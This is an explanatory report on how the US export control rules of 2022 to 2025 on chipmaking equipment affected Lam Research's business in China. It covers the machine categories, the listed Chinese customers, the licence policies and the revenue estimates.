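# How the October 2023 and December 2024 US export control updates affected Lam Research

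## Lam Research, its business in China and the rules before October 2023

Lam Research is a US maker of chipmaking machines, and China is one of its largest markets. In October 2023 and again in December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, tightened its limits on selling such machines to Chinese chipmakers. Lam saw no material effect from the 2023 update and estimated that the 2024 update would reduce its 2025 revenue by about $700 million. Both updates amended rules that BIS had issued in October 2022, which hit Lam much harder. The company first expected those rules to cost it $2 billion to $2.5 billion in 2023 alone, a loss separate from the effects of the two updates.

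### What Lam sells, and to whom

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits on a silicon wafer layer by layer. Deposition machines coat the wafer with a thin film of material, such as metal or an insulator. Lithography machines, which other companies make, print a pattern over the film, and etch machines cut away whatever the pattern leaves exposed, usually with a plasma of reactive gas. The fab repeats this cycle many times to finish a chip. Etch and deposition are Lam's main businesses, so the company does best when chips have many layers and deep structures.

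Its customers make logic chips, DRAM and NAND. Logic chips, such as processors, do the computing; some companies make their own, and foundries make them to other companies' designs. DRAM is a computer's fast working memory, and NAND is the flash memory that keeps data when the power is off. NAND makers need a great deal of etch and deposition because they build upwards. They deposit a tall pile of alternating films and then etch narrow holes through the whole pile, which lets them form memory cells at every level. According to Lam Research's *LRCX Q1 2023 Earnings Call* (2022), NAND brought in 39% of revenue from new machines in the quarter that ended in September 2022, the last before the rules changed. Foundries brought in 34%, other logic makers 14% and DRAM makers 13%. (Lam's fiscal year ends in June, which is why a call held in October 2022 carries the label "Q1 2023".)

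Lam also sells machines for making high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of DRAM chips that sit beside AI processors and feed them data quickly. Through-silicon vias connect the chips in a stack. Manufacturers make these vertical connections by etching holes through the silicon and filling them with copper. In Lam Research's *LRCX Q4 2023 Earnings Call* (2023), held that July, chief executive Tim Archer said Lam had a 100% share of the machines for these steps at the leading memory makers.

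Lam's Customer Support Business Group brought in nearly $1.9 billion of the company's total revenue of about $5.1 billion in the September 2022 quarter. The group sells spare parts, upgrades, maintenance and other services for machines already in fabs. It also sells the Reliant line of refurbished and newly built older-generation machines, mostly to mature-node fabs, which use older processes with larger features. Demand for spares depends on how heavily fabs use their machines, while demand for Reliant depends on investment in mature nodes. By October 2022, customers' fabs had almost 80,000 Lam process chambers, the compartments in which its machines treat wafers. When a licence requirement stops Lam from supplying a customer, Lam loses sales of parts and services for the machines already there as well as the next order for new ones.

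### How a US export control works

A US company may need a BIS licence solely because of the item it is selling, how the buyer will use it, or who the buyer is.

Item controls are based on the Commerce Control List, in which BIS describes goods, software and technology in technical terms. A machine that matches a description needs a licence for export to certain countries, regardless of who orders it. Under an end-use control, the licence requirement depends on what the buyer will make, regardless of the item, and therefore on what the exporter knows about the buyer's factory. BIS controls exports to specific buyers mainly through the Entity List, which names organisations to which companies may not ship controlled goods without a licence. BIS usually refuses these licences.

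Suppose Lam has an older deposition machine whose type does not require a licence for export to China. Lam may ship it without a licence to a Chinese fab that it knows makes only older chips. If the fab makes advanced NAND, Lam needs a licence because of the end use. If the fab's owner is on the Entity List, Lam needs a licence even if the fab makes only older chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the text of the October 2022 rule, also explains how organisations are added to and removed from the Entity List. To add an organisation, a committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury must have reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to think that it threatens US national security or foreign policy interests. The committee can add an organisation by majority vote but must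 be unanimous to remove one.

BIS also has faster and farther-reaching tools. It can impose a licence requirement on a named company at once, without publishing a rule, by sending an is-informed letter. Foreign direct product rules extend US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. "US persons", including US citizens, permanent residents and companies, need a licence to support certain activities even when the goods involved fall outside US export rules. Support includes shipping, arranging a shipment and servicing a machine. The limit on servicing matters a good deal to Lam because it depends on field engineers to keep its machines running.

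### The October 2022 rules

BIS brought these methods together on 7 October 2022 and aimed them at advanced chipmaking in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), a press release, gives the thresholds beyond which a chip counts as advanced-node:

- logic chips with non-planar transistors (which rise above the wafer surface instead of lying flat in it) at 16 or 14 nanometres or below;
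- DRAM at 18 nanometres half-pitch or less, half-pitch being half the distance between repeated features on the chip;
- NAND with 128 layers or more.

The layer-count threshold for NAND was low for the time, since Lam's NAND customers were by then buying equipment mainly for 192-layer-class chips.

The end-use control had the widest reach for Lam. It covered every item under US export jurisdiction, including spare parts, that an exporter knew would be used to make chips at a Chinese fab beyond one of the thresholds. The test applied to the whole facility. Archer told analysts that, as Lam understood the rule, a fab with mixed production would probably count as restricted, so a customer that wanted machines for permitted chips would have to make those chips in a separate building. An exporter that did not know whether a Chinese fab crossed a threshold still needed a licence for chipmaking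 equipment and related materials, software and technology on the control list.

BIS also added a new category of advanced chipmaking machines to the control list, which the 2023 and 2024 updates later enlarged. From 12 October, it required US persons to hold a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse licence applications for Chinese-owned fabs. It judged applications case by case for fabs whose owners were headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries, and Archer said that the multinationals had received an authorisation that left Lam's business with them effectively unchanged. BIS expected only about 80 extra licence applications a year from the equipment, chipmaking end-use and US-person provisions together. That is few for a trade worth billions, presumably because few exporters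 would apply for a licence they did not expect to get.

Lam's larger rival Applied Materials thought that some of its Chinese customers might adjust their processes to stay outside the rule's thresholds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Applied Materials*.

Lam stopped shipments and support to the restricted fabs within days. Han and Ke reported in *Major US fab toolmakers withdrawing staff from China plants* that Lam, Applied Materials and the US inspection-machine maker KLA began pulling engineers out of Chinese fabs on 12 October 2022, the day the limits on US persons took effect. The Taipei Times (2022) reported that the three companies had begun or were preparing to withdraw staff from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese NAND maker. Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* reported that they had also stopped supplying YMTC with equipment for NAND of 128 layers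 or more.

### The $2 billion to $2.5 billion estimate

On 19 October 2022 Archer told investors that the restrictions would reduce Lam's revenue in calendar 2023 by $2 billion to $2.5 billion. China had supplied 30% of revenue in the quarter just ended and was Lam's largest market (TechNode, 2022). That share was roughly $1.5 billion, or about $6 billion a year at the same rate, so Lam expected to lose a third or more of its Chinese business. This slightly overstates the fall, because the estimate included lost growth that Lam had expected in 2023. The estimate also combined new machines, spares and service, and Archer declined to split them.

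Lam expected the rules to reduce its profit by a larger proportion than its sales. It forecast that its gross margin would slip from 46% to about 44.5% in the following quarter, which chief financial officer Doug Bettinger attributed mainly to the loss of very profitable Chinese customers. Lam expected revenue for the quarter to hold at about $5.1 billion, but Bettinger said it would have been "decently higher" without the rules. Lam did not expect a large write-down on machines built for customers it could no longer supply, since it could rework them for others. But it did not expect those other customers to make up for the lost demand, and Bettinger assumed that most of the blocked Chinese spending would disappear from the 2023 market.

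The South China Morning Post reported that Lam's rival Applied Materials expected to lose $250 million to $550 million in sales in one quarter. Another rival, KLA, prepared for a loss of up to $900 million in 2023, according to Export Compliance Daily's *KLA Said It Got 'Clarification' on US Chip Controls* (2023).

### YMTC's listing

In December 2022 BIS added YMTC to the Entity List, so Lam needed a licence to sell it any item under US export jurisdiction, however old the technology. The earlier limits had depended on which chips YMTC made, but the listing applied whatever it made, so YMTC could no longer regain access to US machines by going back to simpler chips.

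The listing seems to have added little to the loss Lam already expected. In January 2023, according to call excerpts collected by Docoh, the company still estimated the same loss of $2 billion to $2.5 billion from customers it could not ship to, most likely because the October 2022 rules had already taken away most of its YMTC business. Either way, the loss came before the 2023 and 2024 updates, so neither can explain it.

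### Why the figure settled at $2 billion

Lam had given a range because it did not know how to classify some of its planned shipments. In Lam Research's *LRCX Q3 2023 Earnings Call* (2023), held in April, Archer said that the US government had notified Lam of a clarification that allowed it to ship certain machines it had left out of its forecast. He stressed that the technical limits of 7 October had not changed, but Lam now knew how to determine which shipments fell inside them. Bettinger put the added 2023 revenue at "a few hundred million dollars", with shipments due in the second half of the year. Export Compliance Daily reported that KLA told investors at about the same time that it too had received a clarification and could resume some shipments.

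In July, Archer said that the shipments were for older-generation memory and that the effect of the rules on 2023 revenue was now closer to $2 billion. In October, in Lam Research's *LRCX Q1 2024 Earnings Call* (2023), Bettinger said that Lam had come to understand that "one node that a certain customer was doing" was acceptable. He did not name the customer, but he said the permission would last because it came from a better reading of the existing rules and not from a one-off exemption.

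The revision lowered the original estimate by at most a fifth. Chinese chipmakers had a larger effect by moving their spending towards mature-node logic and older memory, for which they could still buy US machines. Many of them were new to Lam and paid deposits. China's share of Lam's revenue fell to 22% in the March 2023 quarter and then rose to 48% in the September quarter. Part of that rise was due to low spending by memory makers elsewhere, but Lam's quarterly revenue from China also rose in dollar terms, to nearly $1.7 billion, which was higher than just before the October 2022 rules.

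## Which machines the two updates added to the controls

By late 2023, Lam's sales in China depended heavily on mature-node fabs, which the October 2022 end-use control did not cover. A control on machines could restrict sales to those fabs because it applies regardless of what the buyer makes. How much each new list of controlled machines cost Lam therefore depended on whether mature-node fabs wanted those machines.

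### The October 2023 list

The first update, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), took effect on 17 November 2023. It abolished the control-list category that the bureau had created for advanced chipmaking machines a year earlier. It moved most of that category's contents into 3B001, a long-standing entry for chipmaking equipment, and added many other items to the entry. Lam needs a licence to ship any of these machines to China, Macau or other destinations under a US arms embargo.

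For Lam, the main addition was etching machines. BIS had dropped an older control on plasma etching in 2015 because countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls, could supply similar machines. The 2022 category covered only deposition machines.

Seven of the sixteen deposition entries in the 2023 rule were reworded versions of 2022 entries, and the other nine were new. The reworded entries include most of those for the thin metal layers around a chip's wiring. A barrier layer keeps copper from spreading into the surrounding material, a liner helps the wiring metal stick, a seed layer gives it a surface to grow on, and a cap covers the top. BIS singled out these layers because, as chips shrink, the wiring limits how well the transistors perform.

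The table lists the main entries next to Lam's products. BIS describes machines by function and doesn't name manufacturers, so every match is an inference. The strongest matches are those where Lam's executives named the same process on the company's October 2023 earnings call.

| Machine | Main thresholds in the rule | Likely Lam match (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Selective etch (new) | Removes silicon germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon | Good: Archer named selective etch as an opportunity in gate-all-around transistors, the newest logic design |
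| High-aspect-ratio etch of insulators (new) | Holes more than 30 times as deep as wide and under 100 nm across; pulsed power; gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds | Good: Archer called Lam a leader in this kind of etch |
| Directional etch with fine temperature control (new) | Pulsed power and fast gas valves, as above; a wafer holder with 20 or more separately controlled temperature elements | Likely, from Lam's general plasma etch business |
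| Cobalt plating (restated and widened) | Any wafer-processing machine designed for it | Partial: Lam named copper plating, not cobalt |
| Atomic layer deposition of tungsten (restated) | Fills a whole interconnect or a channel under 40 nm wide, below 500 °C | Likely, from Lam's general deposition business |
| Low-k insulator deposition (new) | Fills gaps under 25 nm between metal lines; dielectric constant below 3.3 | Likely, from Lam's general deposition business |
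| Silicon and silicon-germanium epitaxy, the growth of a crystal layer on the wafer (new) | Several chambers under high vacuum or inert gas; a pre-clean chamber; 685 °C or below | None apparent |
| Equipment for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) photoresist, the light-sensitive film used in the most advanced lithography (new) | Any equipment designed to coat, deposit, bake or develop it | Good: Archer put Lam's dry-resist opportunity at $1.5 billion over five years |

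The EUV entry probably had little effect on Lam's sales in China. An older control already covered EUV lithography machines, and a fab without them has no use for EUV resist.

### Why the 2023 list cost Lam almost nothing

Lam held its call the day after BIS released the rule. Krish Sankar, an analyst at TD Cowen, noted that BIS had added atomic layer etching, which removes material a few atoms deep at a time, and asked what the new restrictions would cost Lam in 2024. Bettinger said they would have no material effect beyond the existing $2 billion. Archer explained that the rule now named specific machines, but chipmakers already used those types to make the chips that the 2022 rules restricted. Lam had therefore included the lost sales in its original estimate.

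A Chinese foundry might want a Lam machine that deposits a low-k insulator into 20 nm gaps between metal lines, for a fab making 7 nm logic chips. Before October 2022, Lam could ship it without a licence if the foundry was not on the Entity List. Under the 2022 rules, Lam needs a licence because of the end use, since 7 nm is more advanced than the 16/14 nm threshold. BIS presumes refusal, so Lam takes the order out of its forecast. From November 2023, the machine also matches an entry on the control list, so Lam needs a licence because of the item as well. BIS applies the same review policy, and because Lam had already lost this sale under the 2022 rules, the new entry does not reduce its sales further.

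The 2023 rule could cost Lam additional revenue only where a fab outside the end-use control wanted a listed machine. If the same foundry had ordered the machine for a 28 nm fab, Lam would have needed a licence for the first time, though BIS promised to review such applications case by case. BIS thought these orders would be rare. It found that the added machines were, "with limited exceptions", useful only for making logic chips with non-planar transistors or at 16/14 nm or below, which supports Archer's account.

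BIS also narrowed some of the 2022 descriptions after chip companies complained that these covered machines for older chips. In several entries, it changed the wording from machines "capable of" a process to machines "designed for" it. It dropped the entry for machines that deposit a cobalt layer 10 nm thick or less on top of metal wiring after a commenter pointed out that fabs widely used these machines for 65 nm chips.

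The rule also eased a possible burden on the supply side. US toolmakers that have parts made in China had faced licence requirements on the items they sent there for the work. BIS gave them a temporary general licence for less sensitive items until the end of 2025, and in December 2024 extended it by a year.

### The December 2024 list

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) contains the second update's machine controls, loosening some and tightening others. Exporters had to comply with the equipment provisions by 31 December 2024.

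BIS moved seven kinds of machine, including high-aspect-ratio etch tools, from 3B001 to a new category, 3B993. This category is for machines that help make advanced-node chips but also have legitimate uses at mature nodes. BIS decided that they did not warrant a nationwide licence requirement or a presumption of refusal. It said it moved the seven because of their "node-agnostic nature" and established use in mature fabs.

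So the overlap in 2023 was less complete than Archer's answer implied. For about a year, Lam needed a licence to sell a high-aspect-ratio etch machine even to a mature Chinese fab. Lam reported no material loss, so either BIS granted enough of these licences or few mature fabs wanted the machines.

BIS also added machines to 3B001. Apart from two etch machines for through-silicon vias, the additions closest to Lam's business were for deposition:

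- low-k insulators cured with ultraviolet light on the same platform, in films 6 to 20 nm thick over metal features repeating at less than 24 nm, with a dielectric constant below 3.0;
- atomic layer deposition of molybdenum or ruthenium, with a metal source designed to run above 75 °C and a hydrogen-containing gas at 30 torr or more;
- insulators with a dielectric constant above 40, in holes more than 200 times as deep as wide, for future three-dimensional DRAM;
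- tungsten deposited by a physical process into holes at least three times as deep as wide, with electromagnets guiding the ions.

The 3B993 category also gained new machines, including etch machines for DRAM capacitors, which cut holes more than 30 times as deep as they are wide and less than 40 nm across. Another entry covers a less capable version of the directional etch machine added to the controls in 2023, with gas valves that switch in under 500 milliseconds instead of 300 and ten temperature elements instead of twenty. A companion category, 3B994, covers ion implantation and optical measurement machines, which are outside Lam's main businesses.

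BIS now limited the advanced entries in 3B001 to machines that it thought chipmakers used only for advanced-node chips, or that toolmakers had designed specifically for those chips. Lam had already lost most of the Chinese buyers for these machines, so the additions probably cost it little by themselves. The 3B993 machines mattered more when the buyer was on the Entity List, because BIS paired the new categories with stricter rules for certain listed companies.

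The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) extended 3B993 and 3B994 to components and accessories specially designed for the machines. The categories then affected some of Lam's spares and upgrades as well as its new machines.

The December rule also controlled software for developing or producing the listed machines, which matters mainly to companies trying to build rival equipment. Its provision on software keys, the codes that let a customer use or renew a program, is more relevant to Lam's service business. A key now has the same classification as the software it unlocks, or the software classification that corresponds to the hardware it unlocks. If BIS adds a customer to the Entity List after a sale, the supplier may need a licence to renew that customer's access. Lam sells software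 that analyses data from its machines, so the provision could block some renewals, although Lam has given no figure. BIS did not change its policies for keys that switch on dormant features.

### The new definition of advanced DRAM

A change in the definition of an advanced-node chip can cost Lam more than a new entry on the machine list, because once a fab makes chips that meet the definition, Lam needs a licence for everything it sells there, including spare parts.

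The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found that DRAM makers could get around the 2022 half-pitch limit by designing more compact memory cells or stacking them, which fit more memory into a given area without reducing the half-pitch. In December 2024 it therefore replaced half-pitch with two tests. A DRAM chip counted as advanced if its memory cell area was less than 0.0019 square micrometres or its memory density was more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. BIS said it intended only to prevent future workarounds, not to change the control's current reach.

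The Bureau of Industry and Security had taken its earlier DRAM limits from an industry roadmap that described 18 nm DRAM with a theoretical model, and real 18 nm chips turned out to be less dense. In January 2025 it changed the limits to a cell area of less than 0.0026 square micrometres and a memory density of more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre. It also added a third test, more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die, and a chip needs to meet only one of the three.

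| Measure | October 2022 | December 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-pitch | 18 nm or less | Dropped | Dropped |
| Cell area | None | Under 0.0019 µm² | Under 0.0026 µm² |
| Memory density | None | Over 0.288 Gb/mm² | Over 0.20 Gb/mm² |
| Through-silicon vias per die | None | None | Over 3,000 |

For example, a chip with a cell area of 0.0022 square micrometres and a density of 0.25 gigabits per square millimetre does not count as advanced under the December limits but does under both January limits. BIS acknowledged that the January limits covered DRAM fabs that the December definition had missed.

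### The limits on HBM chips and on machines for making HBM

The December rule restricted HBM in two ways, and only one of them applies to anything Lam sells.

The limit on chips covers exports to China of HBM stacks with a bandwidth density (data rate divided by area) above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), every HBM stack then in production was above the limit. BIS presumes that it will refuse a licence if the buyer is headquartered in China. Stacks already packaged with a processor fall under the separate rules for processors. A licence exception allows some shipments to packaging sites of stacks below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre.

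Lam makes no memory chips, so the controls on selling HBM to China don't reduce its sales directly. They could do so indirectly if its memory customers bought fewer machines as a result. That seems unlikely to have mattered much while HBM was under-supplied, as Archer described it in October 2023, because manufacturers with more orders than chips can sell to other customers.

The limits on machines apply to Lam's products. One new 3B001 entry covers machines that etch through-silicon vias at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres per minute, with depth varying by no more than 2% across the wafer. BIS believed the 10:1 ratio described vias in advanced packaging but not those in older processes. Another entry covers machines for "reveal" etching, which removes silicon from the back of the wafer until the ends of the vias show. These machines have at least two independent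 power sources and two gas sources, correct for uneven wafer thickness and detect when to stop.

Lam also sells the machines that fill vias with copper, but 3B001 has no entry for this kind of copper plating. Lam may still need a licence to sell one to a Chinese HBM maker because of the end use or the customer. The January test of 3,000 vias per die makes the end-use control more likely to apply, since an HBM die can count as advanced because of its number of vias alone.

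The direct loss was probably small at first. On the October 2023 call, Harlan Sur of JPMorgan recalled that Lam had valued its worldwide advanced-packaging business, which includes HBM, at about $200 million a year. Archer expected it to pass $1 billion within a few years. BIS noted that China's own AI chips relied on imported HBM, which suggests that Chinese factories were not yet making much of it. Lam mainly stood to lose the chance to equip a Chinese HBM industry as it grew.

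### Can a fab use mature-node machines for advanced chips?

On the October 2023 call, UBS analyst Timothy Arcuri said that a chipmaker could buy etch and deposition machines for 28 nm production and use them for 7 nm, less efficiently but well enough to work. If so, a fab could legally buy machines for mature chips and then use them to make advanced ones.

Archer doubted that the practice was "quite as common" as Arcuri suggested, though neither man offered figures. Archer did not dispute the technical point, and he said that Lam made sure it complied with the rules.

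BIS's later decisions support Arcuri on the engineering. In 2024 it classed high-aspect-ratio etch as node-agnostic, and it added the less capable directional etch machine to 3B993 because it thought the machine could also help make advanced-node chips. It also noted that fabs can make advanced-node chips on older lithography machines through multipatterning, which builds up one fine pattern from several coarser ones. These findings don't test the specific step from 28 nm to 7 nm, but they make it hard to defend a clean division between mature and advanced machines.

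How often Chinese fabs do this is less clear. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) evidently took the risk seriously, but it published no count of cases. When a commenter on the 2022 rules warned that Chinese foundries might resell their production lines to military manufacturers, BIS agreed that transfers within China were a concern, but noted that they already needed authorisation and that equipment suppliers usually had staff on site. In December 2024 it added warning signs that exporters must investigate before going ahead, including an order from a mature fab for equipment designed for advanced chips, a request to service a machine that someone has altered for more advanced work, and a mature fab physically connected to an advanced one.

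Lam earns the same money from a machine it lawfully sells to a 28 nm fab whatever the fab later does with it, so Arcuri's point, unlike a new restriction, does not imply lower revenue for Lam. Lam could lose revenue through BIS's response. If BIS cannot tell from a machine's specifications what chips it will make, it can either restrict mature-node machines for the whole of China, which would cost Lam far more, or restrict what the companies it distrusts can buy.

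## Which customers Lam could no longer supply

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) paired its new machine controls with restrictions on named Chinese companies. Its *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) added 140 organisations to the list and changed 14 existing entries. It also designated 16 organisations, nine of them newly listed, as Footnote 5 entities, which are subject to a stricter foreign direct product rule. The listings took effect on 2 December, and exporters had to comply with the Footnote 5 requirements by 31 December.

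### The chip factories among the new names

Most of the 140 supply the chip industry rather than make chips. They include Naura and Piotech, which make machines that compete with Lam's, and SiCarrier, a toolmaker with ties to the Chinese electronics company Huawei. Others sell gases, materials or design software. BIS also listed two investment firms, JAC Capital and Wise Road Capital, and the electronics group Wingtech, for helping the Chinese government acquire foreign chip companies. Lam had few machine sales to lose from these listings.

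Lam's likely customers are among the nine new Footnote 5 entities. Four of the nine make chips: SwaySure, Pengxinxu, SiEn and Wuhan Xinxin (XMC). The other five are research organisations, which usually buy far fewer machines than chip factories do. BIS listed SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn because they might help Huawei obtain advanced chips made in China. It did not say they were already making such chips, so the October 2022 end-use control may not have stopped Lam from supplying them.

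The seven older entries are Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry; three SMIC subsidiaries; the logic chipmaker PXW; the DRAM maker Fujian Jinhua; and a Shanghai research centre.

Lam has attributed its loss to "a handful of customers" without naming them. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, uses data the committee collected from Lam, Applied Materials, KLA, the Dutch lithography company ASML and Lam's Japanese rival Tokyo Electron (TEL). The committee found that SMIC Beijing, SwaySure, Pengxinxu, SiEn and YMTC were each among the 30 largest Chinese customers of all five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024. BIS had already listed YMTC in 2022, so the other four are the best candidates for Lam's "handful", though this is an inference.

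| Chipmaker | BIS licence policy from December 2024 | Was it a Lam customer? |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC (parent company) | Presumes refusal, but decides case by case on items for 200 mm wafers at a 200 mm factory | Inferred |
| SMIC Beijing, SMIC Northern and SMIC South China | Presumes refusal for everything | Confirmed for SMIC Beijing; inferred for the others |
| Seven other SMIC affiliates, including those in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Tianjin | Presumes refusal, with some exceptions | Inferred |
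| SwaySure, Pengxinxu | Presumes refusal for the more sensitive machines; decides case by case on other items | Confirmed |
| SiEn | Presumes refusal for everything | Confirmed |
| XMC | Presumes refusal, with some exceptions; some older equipment needs no licence | Inferred |
| PXW | Unchanged, but Footnote 5 now applies | Inferred; it was a top customer of two toolmakers that the committee did not name |
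| Fujian Jinhua | Unchanged, but Footnote 5 now applies | Inferred |

Under one of the exceptions for the seven SMIC affiliates and XMC, BIS decides licence applications case by case when a foreign-made product does the same job and needs no US licence, according to the law firm Covington.

For SMIC, the change in licence policy mattered more than the Footnote 5 label. BIS had put the company on the Entity List in December 2020 but presumed refusal only for equipment "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nm and below. It considered other applications case by case and granted most of them. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that one toolmaker had applied for 196 licences for SMIC and its affiliates between January 2021 and December 2024. BIS approved 110, refused 22 and returned 32 without a decision, and the other 32 were still pending. BIS also approved 39 of another toolmaker's 66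 applications. The committee did not say whether either company was Lam, but the approvals show that suppliers could still sell to SMIC's mature fabs until December 2024.

### Why the restrictions hit Reliant

Lam's Reliant machines rarely meet the technical thresholds in BIS's machine controls, but Lam still needs a licence to sell one to a company on the Entity List. In November 2024, Lam could sell SiEn a refurbished etch machine if it knew that SiEn's factory made only mature chips. A month later, Lam needed a licence, which BIS would refuse by default. The same applied to spare parts for machines SiEn already had.

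BIS still lets SMIC seek items for its older 200 mm lines, which use smaller wafers than modern fabs, and lets SwaySure and Pengxinxu seek items outside the more sensitive categories. Lam may have to wait for a decision in each case, so a customer planning a production line may prefer a supplier that can promise delivery.

XMC has the most generous terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a licence exception for listed fabs that do not currently make advanced-node chips, and XMC was the only one eligible. Lam can use the exception to ship less advanced equipment, but it must notify BIS 45 days before each shipment, report the installation within 30 days and confirm every year that the fab is not using the machine for advanced-node chips. Lam cannot use the exception to maintain more sensitive machines that XMC already owns. BIS expected 306 advance notices a year from all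 exporters, which suggests it expected XMC to keep buying.

### A machine from Lam's Malaysian factory

An ordinary Entity List restriction covers anything shipped from the United States, but a foreign-made machine can fall outside US export rules if controlled US parts make up only a small share of its value. BIS found that Chinese companies of concern had continued to buy foreign-made machines that depended on US technology, software or tools, so it wrote the Footnote 5 rule to cover those sales.

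Suppose SiEn orders an older etch machine from Lam's factory in Malaysia. Lam has to work through five questions:

1. **Does the rule cover this type of machine?** It probably does. The rule covers some 3B001 machines, all of 3B993 and 3B994, and most of 3B991, a broad category of less advanced chipmaking equipment.
2. **Does the machine depend on US technology?** It meets this test if it contains a single chip made with US-designed equipment. BIS tells exporters to assume that any chip qualifies, because chip factories use US tools so widely. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* compares this to the princess and the pea.
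3. **Is a Footnote 5 entity involved?** SiEn is the buyer, so the answer is yes.
4. **Where does the machine ship from, and where is the seller's parent company based?** Malaysia is outside Country Group A:5, a list of close US partners. Lam's headquarters are in the United States, which is not among the 33 countries whose companies get easier terms. Lam therefore needs a licence.
5. **Will BIS grant the licence?** It presumes refusal for SiEn.

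Lam is at a disadvantage on the fourth question. If TEL shipped the same older machine from a factory in Malaysia, it would not need a US licence under this rule, because its headquarters are in Japan, one of the 33 countries. It would need a licence to ship a machine in 3B993 from Malaysia. If TEL shipped from Japan, it would not need a US licence under this rule for either machine.

The 33 countries are Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Iceland, Switzerland and every EU member except Cyprus and Malta. BIS exempted them because their governments belong to international export control groups and can impose their own restrictions on the key machines. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Israel and Malaysia are not on the list.

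The rule probably closed a legal route. Before December 2024, Lam could in principle have shipped a Malaysian-built machine with little US content to a listed company's mature fab without a licence. It could not have shipped one to an advanced fab, because the limits on US persons already barred its staff from helping. There is no public evidence that Lam used this route. Lam did not need it for SwaySure, Pengxinxu or SiEn, which it could supply from any factory until BIS listed them. After the listing, the rule stopped Lam from switching to Malaysian machines to supply those three.

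### What stayed open

BIS left CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, off the Entity List, and the company is not among the 140 additions or the 14 changed entries. Lam still needs a licence to supply any CXMT fab that makes advanced-node DRAM, but it can sell most equipment to any fab that does not. The committee found that four of the five toolmakers sold to CXMT and that all five, including Lam, sold to its unrestricted Beijing affiliate, Changxin Jidian.

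The Footnote 5 rule may also affect CXMT. ArentFox Schiff describes the rule as covering any fab in China that makes advanced logic or DRAM, listed or not. The December text covers only Footnote 5 entities, but the Bureau of Industry and Security amended the package in January 2025, which may explain the difference. Even if the rule doesn't cover CXMT, Lam would gain little by supplying CXMT's advanced lines from Malaysia, because the limits on US persons apply there too.

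YMTC is not a Footnote 5 entity, so the December package changed little in NAND, where Lam had already lost its main Chinese customer.

| Segment in China | Closed before October 2023 | Closed by the October 2023 update | Closed by the December 2024 package | Still open after the package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | Fabs at 16/14 nm or below | Almost nothing more | Foreign-built machines for SMIC and PXW; several research centres | Almost nothing |
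| DRAM | Fabs at 18 nm half-pitch or less; Fujian Jinhua, through its earlier listing | Almost nothing more | Most sensitive equipment for SwaySure; foreign-built machines for Fujian Jinhua | CXMT fabs below the advanced-node limits |
| NAND | Fabs making 128 layers or more; all of YMTC | Almost nothing more | Almost nothing more | Unlisted fabs making fewer than 128 layers |
| Mature-node foundry | Little, though SMIC needed licences | Newly listed machines, subject to case-by-case review | SiEn and most of SMIC; part of the trade with Pengxinxu and XMC | Unlisted foundries, such as Hua Hong |
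| Foreign-owned factories | Little, because BIS authorised the multinationals | Little | Little | Most sales; BIS presumed approval for owners from the United States and partner countries |

BIS did not classify SwaySure or Pengxinxu by product, so the table groups them by their main reported businesses, with SwaySure under DRAM and Pengxinxu under mature-node foundry. Lam's largest new losses were probably in mature-node production and DRAM, where its sales had grown after the 2022 rules.

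### The Select Committee's inquiry

The committee began asking Lam about these customers before BIS listed them. In a letter of 7 November 2024, it requested Lam's revenue from Chinese companies on three US government lists, its 30 largest Chinese customers, its export licence applications since 2021 and its plans to move production abroad. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), Lam missed the 1 December deadline and then a second, agreed deadline of 19 December. In February 2025, the committee gave Lam until the 21st and warned that it might compel an answer. Lam eventually provided data, and the October report states that all five toolmakers cooperated.

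The report divides Lam's Chinese revenue in two ways. One counts only customers that were on a US list when they bought from Lam. The other counts every customer that was on a list by February 2025, including those the government added after the sale.

| Lam's revenue by fiscal year | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| From customers on a list at the time of sale, as a share of Chinese revenue | 29% | 7% |
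| From customers on a list by February 2025 | $1.7 billion | $3.7 billion |
| The same, as a share of Chinese revenue | 39% | 59% |
| The same, as a share of worldwide revenue | 10% | 25% |

In the year to June 2024, Lam earned more than $3 billion from Chinese companies that the US government restricted soon afterwards. This is much more than the roughly $700 million Lam expected to lose in 2025, but the two figures measure different things. The committee counted companies as restricted if they were on the Entity List, a Treasury list that limits investment, or a Defense Department list of Chinese military companies. Lam does not necessarily need a licence to supply a company on either of the last two lists. CXMT, for example, counted as restricted although it was not on the Entity List.

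The committee suggested that Lam "may have shifted" sales from restricted customers to substitutes, but did not accuse it of breaking the law. The figures show a large change in who was buying, though Lam may not have caused it. SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn were also leading customers of TEL and ASML, which could mostly still supply the older restricted companies, so the new customers evidently wanted equipment from all three suppliers. TEL's sales moved in the same direction as Lam's, but much less. The share of its Chinese revenue from customers already on a list fell from 24.6% to 21.3%. US restrictions on the older customers probably explain much of why Lam's sales shifted more.

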